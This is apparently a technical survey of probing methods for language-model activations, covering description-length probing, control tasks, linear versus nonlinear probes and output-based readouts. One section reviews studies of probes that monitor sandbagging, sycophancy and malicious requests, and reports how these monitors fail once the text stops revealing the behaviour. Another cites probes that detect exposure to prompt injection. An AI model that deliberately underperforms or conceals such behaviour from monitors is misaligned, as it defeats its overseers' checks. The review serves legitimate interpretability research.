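*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to measure the effort needed to predict the labels from the activations. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts a label with probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the probe's usual loss. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

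The "online code" covers it indirectly. Alice sends a first small block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob both train the same kind of probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

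where the sum runs over the remaining labels and each p comes from a probe that has seen only earlier blocks.

For example, take 1,000 statements, half of them true, and blocks that end after 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 labels. The first block takes 100 bits. If the property is easy to learn, the probes might have losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25 bits per label on the other three blocks, which adds 60 + 80 + 150 bits for a total of 390. If it is hard to learn, the losses might be 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 740. After training on all 1,000 labels, the probes might reach the same accuracy on new examples in both cases, and only the code length would show that the harder property took far more labels to learn.

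The "variational code" includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights in its total length, and its training method removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending all the labels without a probe would take about 5.1 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Online code: real tags (thousand bits) | Online code: random tags (thousand bits) |
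|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is 75% longer. When Voita and Titov changed the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also produced a larger probe for the random tags. At layer 1, pruning left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

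Description length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, replacing ELMo's trained layers with random ones lowered part-of-speech accuracy on layer 1 only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased description length by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

ELMo's layer 1 has higher accuracy and a shorter description length for the real tags than layer 2, although layer 2 has higher selectivity. The shorter description length supports the suspicion that layer 2's selectivity comes from blurred word identity and not from better encoding of grammar.

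The measure still depends on the type of probe and on the dataset. It also gives a good score to any pattern a probe can learn quickly, including a misleading one. If every false statement in a dataset contained the word "not", a probe would need very few labels to learn this pattern, and the code would be short.

### Controls for whole texts

Control tasks assign random tags to word types, which suits properties of single words. Truth, deception and harmful intent are properties of whole texts, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend control tasks to these. A text usually occurs only once, so a probe usually has no chance to reuse a label it memorized for that text.

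Many papers shuffle the labels of individual examples instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification task. Average accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and fell to chance (33%) with the shuffled ones.

This confirms that the score depends on the labels, but it does not measure memorisation. Nothing can predict a random label for an unseen text, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance.

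A more direct safeguard is to test the probe on items that were not in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count the letters in words, trains and tests on different words and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary. Held-out items expose rote learning. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 MLP probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed almost completely on the test data.

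Another approach is to build a control around the shortcut a probe might take. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) still uses random labels for word types, and for properties of two- and three-token sequences it gives each distinct sequence its own random label.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the idea to chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They copied the activation at each token of a chain into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Averaged across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted these labels for new questions with an AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and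 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The obvious shortcut is position, because activations early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe:

- The **origin control** gives every activation at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by working out the position and recalling the label.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still profit from knowing which positions tend to succeed, but nothing else about an activation helps.

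In Llama, the origin control had an average AUROC of 0.62 and the within-position control 0.55, which gives selectivities of 0.22 and 0.28. Position therefore explains little of the real probe's score. Qwen's probe failed on questions about causal judgement, with an AUROC of only 0.52 and a selectivity of −0.02 against the origin control. Neither control tests for other shortcuts, such as detecting whether the correct answer has just appeared in the chain.

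### When the text gives the answer away

A probe may also detect information that is really in the activations but that anyone could have read from the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested this for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning openly mentions the behaviour. Filtering out the tokens that mention it lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

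They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. The models differ as well as the text, so some of the drop may have other causes, but it agrees with the filtering results. A monitor is most useful when the text reveals nothing, and a score from unfiltered tests is weak evidence of how well it works in that case.

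*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the edited texts still contained a strong signal, but it made the probes rank harmless requests above malicious ones almost every time.

Other researchers compare the probe with methods that have no access to the model's activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if conclusions followed from logical premises. Its answer was yes every time. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument absent from its training data, compared with 0.76 for a measure of word overlap and 0.64 for a classifier built on a separate text-encoding model. The activations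 clearly offered more here than the surface of the text. But when models wrote free-form answers, ten simple features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes.

Villuri and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe learns a task by itself. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The text contains everything needed to check the claim, so a probe that could add up the moves could score well even if the model had not worked out the answer. The probe's AUROC was only 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow, compared with 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly follow. This linear probe evidently relied on the model for most of the computation.

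A probe can also score well by reading the question rather than the model's own state. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, from either its own activations or another model's. On full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations worked about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

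### What a control task can and cannot rule out

If a probe does well on the real task and badly on a control task, it is unlikely to have reached its score by memorising labels for the words or positions that the control randomised. This conclusion holds for that probe, that amount of training data and those activations. A high control score is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the probe could have memorised the labels.

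Random labels cannot show whether a probe has learned a general rule, because they contain no rule to learn. For example, a "model" might have activations that merely list the words in a film review. A linear probe trained on labelled reviews could learn to give "superb" a positive weight and "dull" a negative one, and it would classify the sentiment of new reviews quite well. If each review had a random label instead, the probe's accuracy would fall to chance. Selectivity would be high even though only the probe had learned to classify sentiment.

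A control task also can't detect when a label coincides with something else. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive question, and it was 100% accurate. But each type of question came from a single dataset of its own. Labelling the questions by dataset therefore grouped them in exactly the same way, so a probe for the dataset was necessarily 100% accurate too.

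When Sahoo and colleagues removed the dataset's linear trace from the activations, accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the format. That conclusion is too strong, because removing this trace also removes the linear trace of the type of reasoning. These data therefore can't show whether the probe detected the format or the type of reasoning, and shuffling the labels would not help. Testing this would require questions of all three types in the same format, so that the probe could no longer infer the type of reasoning from the dataset.

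## Do nonlinear probes recover more than linear ones?

A nonlinear probe sometimes recovers more than a linear one. In tests of truthfulness the gain is often close to zero, and where it is larger, the probe itself may have computed the property. In theory, a nonlinear probe can recover a property that a linear one misses entirely, as in the XOR example, where the label is whether two features agree. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether language models store truth in such a form.

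### No gain on prepared answers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three datasets of paired examples. These contain factual and false responses to the same kinds of prompt, prepared in advance, so the models only read them. The probes used the last token's activation at the best layer. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

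| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The simplest probe scores an activation only by its position along the mean difference, which is the average activation of the false responses minus that of the factual ones. Penalizing large weights raised logistic regression's score by 0.024, while replacing logistic regression with an MLP changed the score by at most 0.002 in each of the nine combinations.

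Lee and colleagues also built twelve more elaborate designs. Eleven have scores within a dataset, ranging from 0.680 to 0.890, and the twelfth applies only to transfer between datasets. These results are weak evidence about nonlinearity because nine of the eleven end in a logistic regression on derived features. One of them keeps just twelve numbers describing how the length of the activation changes from layer to layer. The direct comparison with an MLP is much better evidence, although the smallest dataset had only about 3,300 training examples for activations with up to 4,096 coordinates. An MLP might need more data than that to find a nonlinear pattern.

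The choice of layer mattered more than the type of probe. Mean AUROC was 0.918 when always using the last layer and 0.941 when always using the middle one. Reaching 0.952 required choosing the best layer with hindsight. To avoid relying on hindsight, Lee and colleagues propose LayerMix, which scores every layer by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest). It then trains a penalised logistic regression on each of the five best layers and averages their probabilities. Its mean AUROC was 0.954, slightly above the best single-layer result, so that result was not a ceiling for a method that reads several layers.

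### A clear gain on the models' own answers

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested smaller models on answers they had written themselves. Each model wrote 32 answers to every trivia question, and software marked an answer as correct if it was close enough to a reference answer. The researchers then appended "True" or "False" to the answer and read the activation at that word. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was right, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one.

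All four combinations are equally common in the training data, so neither the answer nor the appended word predicts the label by itself. For example, even if wrong answers tend to be longer, a long answer still has the label 1 half the time. This balance was meant to stop probes from relying on such shortcuts.

Bhandari and colleagues trained an MLP with three hidden layers and three kinds of linear probe on 640,000 to 1.2 million examples per model, all from the dataset TriviaQA. They then tested the same probes on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives the AUROC of the MLP and of whichever linear probe did best on each test:

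| Model | Test set | MLP | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.671 |
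| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.672 |

On TriviaQA, the MLP leads by 0.05 to 0.10. It also leads in five of the six transfer tests, but two of those leads are below 0.02, and Qwen's MLP loses by 0.10 on PopQA. The average lead over the six transfers is only about 0.02. (Picking the best of three linear probes after the test is generous to the linear side.)

The mean difference did best for Qwen on PopQA, although it had scored only 0.54 on the TriviaQA validation data. Bhandari and colleagues point out an unusual labelling problem in PopQA. Its questions are often ambiguous, and the software marked responses that asked for clarification as wrong, which affected 15.6% of Qwen's responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama asked for clarification even more often (21.7%) and its MLP kept a narrow lead.

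The appended words may have helped with transfer. The researchers also trained MLPs on ordinary correct-or-wrong labels, using the activation at the end of the answer. For two of the three models these MLPs did better on TriviaQA, but they did worse in five of the six transfer tests. We would expect this if ordinary labels encourage shortcuts that work on only one dataset. But the two setups also read different token positions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

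### Was the linear probe fitted well enough?

Lee and colleagues argue that complex probes often look better than linear ones because a linear probe is hard to fit in thousands of dimensions. The difficulty comes from noise that several coordinates share. Suppose one coordinate contains the label, +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a second coordinate contains only the same noise. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.76 by itself. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly the label and raises the AUROC to 1. Subtraction is linear, so this doesn't require an MLP, but the probe has to learn which noise to subtract.

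Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) calculates these corrections explicitly. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes and the covariance matrix Σ records how the coordinates vary together within a class. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has more than eight million distinct entries, and a few thousand examples give a poor estimate of them. "Shrinkage" makes the estimate more stable by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. LDA with shrinkage reached 0.920 in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, which closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and penalised logistic regression.

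A badly chosen penalty can even make a nonlinear probe appear to recover more than a linear one. On instruction-tuned versions of the same three models, an MLP scored 0.950, while logistic regression scored 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a strong one. Testing only the weak penalty would have shown a 0.015 advantage for the MLP, although the better-tuned linear probe beats it.

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether a poor estimate of Σ could explain their own result. They had 280 to 600 training examples per coordinate, far more than Lee and colleagues, so they could estimate Σ well. They also fitted LDA to only 20,000 examples for Llama and Qwen. Using the full training set instead raised AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, which closed 41% and 25% of the gap to the MLP. With the full set, shrinkage changed the scores by at most 0.01. Poor estimation can therefore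 produce a sizeable false gain for the MLP in a small sample, but it does not explain the gain that remained with the full data.

Bhandari and colleagues' arguments may also explain why other studies find linear probes sufficient. Ordinary labels may let a linear probe use surface features of an answer, and earlier work suggests that truth is easier to separate linearly in larger models. Lee and colleagues checked length, the most obvious surface feature. Length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their datasets, and removing its influence changed the probe's score by no more than 0.003. Other differences in style between the factual and false responses could still contribute to the score.

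The two studies may also be measuring different signals. In a pilot experiment with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues took the mean difference from prepared responses and applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and the mean differences for the two kinds of text were almost at right angles. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to prepared responses.

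### Removing one direction defeats every linear probe

Lee and colleagues give another argument for the claim in their title. When they removed the mean difference from the activations, the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They conclude that the mean difference is necessary for detection and dominates the signal. But the theorem in *LEACE* about equal class averages predicts this fall to chance on almost any data, whether or not the signal is linear.

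Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀ and u for δ scaled to length 1. Removing the direction replaces every activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The class averages used to differ by δ. They now differ by δ − (δ · u)u, which is zero because δ points along u. Both classes now have the same average activation, so the theorem applies.

*LEACE* extends the convexity argument from the XOR example to any data. A linear probe's average score over the activations in a class equals its score for their average, so the probe can't do better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class average. When the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the best possible prediction is a constant.

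The theorem requires only that the averages exist, so it also applies to data in which most of the information is nonlinear. For example, we can add a third coordinate to the XOR example that matches the label 60% of the time. The class averages differ only in this coordinate, so logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.6. Removing the mean difference deletes the coordinate and lowers the AUROC to 0.5, but an MLP can still recover every label from the other two features. The weak third coordinate would be "the signal" by the reasoning of Lee and colleagues.

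The example with shared noise shows that the mean difference isn't the whole linear signal either. The mean difference alone gives 0.76 there, while the best linear probe is perfect, even though removing the mean difference leaves nothing that a linear probe can use. The actual results show the same pattern. Some coordinates are useless once the mean difference is removed, but when it is present they help raise the score from 0.834 to 0.952.

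In practice the scores after removal ranged from 0.490 to 0.506 instead of being exactly 0.5, because the researchers calculated the averages on training data and tested on other examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns against a similar inference in medical privacy. If a hospital erases a sensitive attribute from its image data with LEACE, a linear probe's chance score on those same data doesn't show whether one could recover the attribute from new data, or whether an MLP could recover it.

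A removal experiment could test for nonlinear signal if the researchers trained an MLP on the activations that remain. If the MLP fell to chance, that would be evidence that the removed direction carried the signal. Lee and colleagues report removal scores from linear classifiers, so the best evidence for their view is still that the MLP did no better than a linear probe on the intact activations.

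### The agreement label favours the MLP

Bhandari and colleagues' result has the opposite problem. Their label records whether the appended word agrees with the answer's correctness, which makes it an XOR. If a model represents correctness along one direction and the appended word along another, a linear probe fails on this label and an MLP succeeds, even though the model represents correctness linearly.

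LDA, a linear probe, still scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on TriviaQA, so the averages must differ, and the models must have computed the agreement to some extent. The MLP could have gained its extra 0.05 to 0.10 by doing more of this computation itself. Bhandari and colleagues mention this possibility in their limitations and leave it for future work.

The XOR also weakens the protection that balanced labels give against shortcuts. Suppose half the answers are short, and 70% of the short answers are correct but only 30% of the long ones. Length alone doesn't predict the agreement label. But a probe that predicts agreement for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and disagreement otherwise, is right 70% of the time. An MLP can learn this rule, but a linear probe can't learn it from separate directions for length and the appended word, so the balanced labels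 protect the linear probes from this shortcut much better.

A fairer check would use two linear probes, one trained only on texts that end in "True" and the other only on texts that end in "False":

p = σ(w_True · h + b_True) after "True", and p = σ(w_False · h + b_False) after "False"

The researchers appended the word themselves, so they could train a separate linear probe for each word and always know which one to use. Within one group the label is whether the answer is correct, and within the other it is whether the answer is wrong, so no XOR remains. If the two linear probes together matched the MLP, the nonlinear gain would have come from combining correctness with the appended word. If an MLP still did clearly better within each group, that would be evidence that the model encodes correctness nonlinearly. Both kinds of probe could use answer length within a group, so the comparison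 would at least be even. This check follows from how the labels are defined, and Bhandari and colleagues do not report it.

They also applied the trained probes to the end of the answer, with no word appended. On Gemma, the MLP probe still had an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.639 for the best linear probe, which suggests that it partly reads correctness itself. On Llama and Qwen, the MLP probe did not score significantly above chance. The Llama and Qwen results are hard to interpret, because a probe that has learned to compare an answer with an appended word has no defined task when the word is missing.

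They also measured how many directions the MLP probe on Gemma needs. With the activations reduced to the 16 directions in which they are largest, the probe kept 72% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but had no significant signal left on PopQA. With 256 directions, it lost almost nothing on either dataset. This is good evidence that a small subspace can look sufficient on one dataset and fail on another, but it isn't evidence of nonlinearity, since a linear probe can also use 256 directions.

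### Why features might be linear

Researchers expect a linear probe to be enough because of the linear representation hypothesis. In the hypothesis's strong form, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the few features present in the text.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of transformers forces them to represent features linearly. Attention heads multiply the activations they read by a fixed matrix, and the final layer scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of coordinates. For one of these linear steps to extract a feature in many contexts, the feature has to affect the same weighted sum in all of them. According to their theorem, the relevant information must then lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts.

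The theorem applies only to features that a linear step can recover, and it doesn't establish that a particular property, such as truth, is one of them. Attention heads also use activations nonlinearly to compute how much weight each token gets, and Saurez and colleagues exclude this case.

In an experiment without the assumption, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run the network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded too. Ordinary transformers have a linear output layer, but they also have an MLP inside every layer, and there is no obvious reason for a feature that only these MLPs use to be linear.

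Even features that are stored as directions can be hard to read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation, where each feature adds its own direction to the activation, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read the feature back. A model with more features than coordinates can't keep all the directions at right angles, so features interfere with each other. With m possible features, of which at most k are present at once, the number of coordinates needed grows roughly as follows:

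- **With a nonlinear decoder**, k log(m/k) coordinates are enough, up to a constant factor.
- **With a linear decoder**, k² log m are enough, and the necessary number is at least (k² / log k) log(m/k), again up to constant factors.

Doubling the number of features present roughly doubles the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the number a linear decoder needs. A model could therefore have enough dimensions to store its features as directions but too few for a linear probe to read them cleanly. A nonlinear probe might do better by working out which other features are present and correcting for them. That improvement would not mean that the model stores the probed feature in a nonlinear form.

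### Circles and onions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that don't fit the strong hypothesis. The language models they studied arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The circle of weekdays comes close to meeting this definition. The paper also gives evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day comes a given number of days after another.

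When the days of the week are arranged in a circle, whether a linear probe can read a label depends on the label. Each day is the furthest point of the circle in its own direction, so a probe with one set of weights per day can identify all seven. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a straight line can also separate the weekend from the other days. But no straight line in the plane of the circle separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because other days lie between them. An MLP could learn this label, and its advantage over a linear probe would come from the circular arrangement. Engels and colleagues note that their circles are still linear in the weaker sense that they lie in a small linear subspace.

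They also suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little support for this. When they moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle, the model's later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in another direction shifted it by one to two hours. The weekdays seem to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. A probe that decoded a continuous time of day from the angle would be reading a quantity that the circle doesn't represent.

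*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* gives a stronger counterexample.

The experiments in this 2024 paper used gated recurrent units, a type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector. The networks had to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 coordinates, stored the token at each position by magnitude rather than direction. The researchers call these "onion" representations because the tokens lie in layers of different sizes.

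A simplified onion shows why a linear probe does poorly. Suppose a single number stores two tokens, each +1 or −1, as the first token plus one tenth of the second. The four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign of the number gives the first token. The second token is +1 when the number is 1.1 or −0.9, and −1 when it is 0.9 or −1.1, so no single cutoff separates its two values. A nonlinear decoder can read the first token, subtract it, and then read the second from the remainder. Larger networks, with 128 coordinates or more, learned to store the tokens in separate linear subspaces, so networks may use the onion mainly when they have too few coordinates to do this.

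### When a gain reveals a missed representation

An MLP probe's gain over a linear probe is evidence of a missed representation only if the linear probe was fitted well, the MLP did not get its result by memorising, and the MLP could not have computed the label by combining simpler features.

Fitting can also make a nonlinear probe score lower than a linear one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) compares probes that detect whether a model has read text containing hidden malicious instructions. On held-out data, linear probes scored between 0.948 and 0.972, depending on the layer, and MLPs between 0.892 and 0.947. But all the probes used the same learning rate and ten rounds of training, and the MLPs may have needed different settings. An MLP can make the same predictions as a linear probe, so a lower score reflects its training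 or a lack of data.

Small gains are also easy to dismiss too quickly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that an MLP improved AUROC on medical questions by 0.037 on average, but concludes that the MLP found nothing meaningful because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. Overlapping intervals don't show that two probes are equally good, and a modest gain that recurs across many conditions can be real even if no single condition is conclusive.

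Memorisation can produce a much larger false gain. *Steerable but Not Decodable* used an MLP to look for the colour of an object in the activations of six models. The correct colour was among the probe's ten highest-ranked answers 82% to 88% of the time. On a control task with random labels, the figure was 88% to 99%. Without the control, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the colour was decodable in all six models.

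The MLP could still be computing the label from features that the model represents separately. To test for this, researchers can look for a simpler set of labels, as with the two probes for "True" and "False", or with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT. If linear probes for the simpler labels recover everything the MLP did, the original linear probe missed a combination of features that the model might not represent at all.

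If the gain survives these checks, a researcher can try to identify the nonlinear form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues for asking which families of nonlinear probe are justified, since a probe that can learn any function may succeed because of its own capacity. For the onion, a suitable probe would read one layer, subtract it and read the next. It could not learn an arbitrary rule, so if it matched a large MLP on new sequences, that would be good evidence that the network stores its tokens in layers and that the linear score had underestimated what the network represents.

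## Can other ways of reading a model beat the supervised probe?

Other readouts sometimes match or beat a supervised probe. When researchers simply prompt a model for an answer, it is usually less accurate than a probe, but better prompts can narrow the gap and fine-tuning can sometimes close it. A probe reads only the activations it is given, so it can miss facts stored in the weights and answers the model has not yet computed. Newer decoders describe activations in words, and these descriptions can include properties nobody thought to label. It is still unclear whether decoders read a labelled property more accurately than a probe does.

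### Ranking answers with a probe and with outputs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For one question and one way of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

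K resembles an AUROC calculated within a single question. An ordinary AUROC pools the answers to all questions, so a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can earn a high AUROC, but it would not raise K.

Three of their scores use the model's outputs:

- **P(a|q)** is the probability that the model would write answer a to question q.
- **Normalised P(a|q)** corrects this probability for the length of the answer.
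- **P(True)** is the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

The fourth is a linear probe on the model's activations after it processes the question and the answer. On the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", Gemma-2-9B had two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Of the eight possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, P(a|q) ranked three correctly, the normalised version two, P(True) five and the probe all eight.

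The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each wrote 1,000 answers per question, and a different model judged them. For 64% of questions, the reference answer did not appear among these answers, so the researchers added it.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. P(True) was the best output score every time, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

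The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose each model's answer gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for P(a|q) and 21.2% for the model's default answer. A perfect judge would have reached 44.3% with the same candidates. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest output score.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts from its labels, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping questions from its training data. But it did learn from 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations, while the output scores used none. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every possible score based on outputs, and the paper tests only three. A prompt with worked examples, or a small classifier that combines the three scores, might have narrowed the gap, so the best output score is not a ceiling. The probe's score is not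 a ceiling either, because Gekhman and colleagues chose a linear probe to show that hidden knowledge exists and did not look for the best way to read it.

### Asking the model a better question

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared reading a model's activations with one common way of reading its output. From 50 labelled questions, they computed the average difference between the model's activations for correct and wrong answers. For each new question, they chose the candidate answer whose activations lay furthest in that direction. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 48% to 80%. Logistic regression trained on the same examples did about equally well.

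The 48% came from scoring each answer by the probability the model gave to its text, averaged over its tokens. No prompt showed the model all four options together. Listing them and having the model choose a letter might have recovered some of the apparent hidden knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the direction's lead over the same output score was larger, at 38 to 52 points across five models. Another version of the study has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

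Fine-tuning can close a gap that prompting leaves open. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They compared the models' answers after one worked example with a linear probe on the last token of the question. They then fine-tuned the models to answer, with and without an extra term in the loss that rewards activations from which a probe can read the comparison. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

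| Model | Prompted answer | Probe on original model | Fine-tuned answer | Fine-tuned with probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
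| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning beats the probe only for Llama-3.1-8B. With the probe term, fine-tuned answers also beat the probe for Mistral and Qwen3, though Qwen3's lead is only 0.1 points. A probe's score therefore isn't a limit on what researchers can get from a model with labels. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so part of the gain may be a skill the original model lacked, and these results don't show that the original activations contained more than the probe found.

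The prompted scores are weak evidence of how well prompting can work. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the format of the example, and Yuchi and colleagues found that more examples helped.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations add to a detector based on outputs, which is more useful for someone who can read both. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though the activations alone were a better detector there than on the multiple-choice questions. The output-based detector was already close to perfect on the identifier task, so a probe could score high and still add almost nothing.

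### Other tokens and other features

A probe on the last token can miss information that is easier to read elsewhere. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*Language Models Know More Than They Show*, 2025) detected errors better than existing methods by probing the tokens that contain the answer. In a reply such as "The capital is Paris, which lies on the Seine", the probe would read the activations at "Paris" instead of at the end.

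An attention probe learns where to look. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a version that gives each token position t a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

s_t = q · h_t + r t

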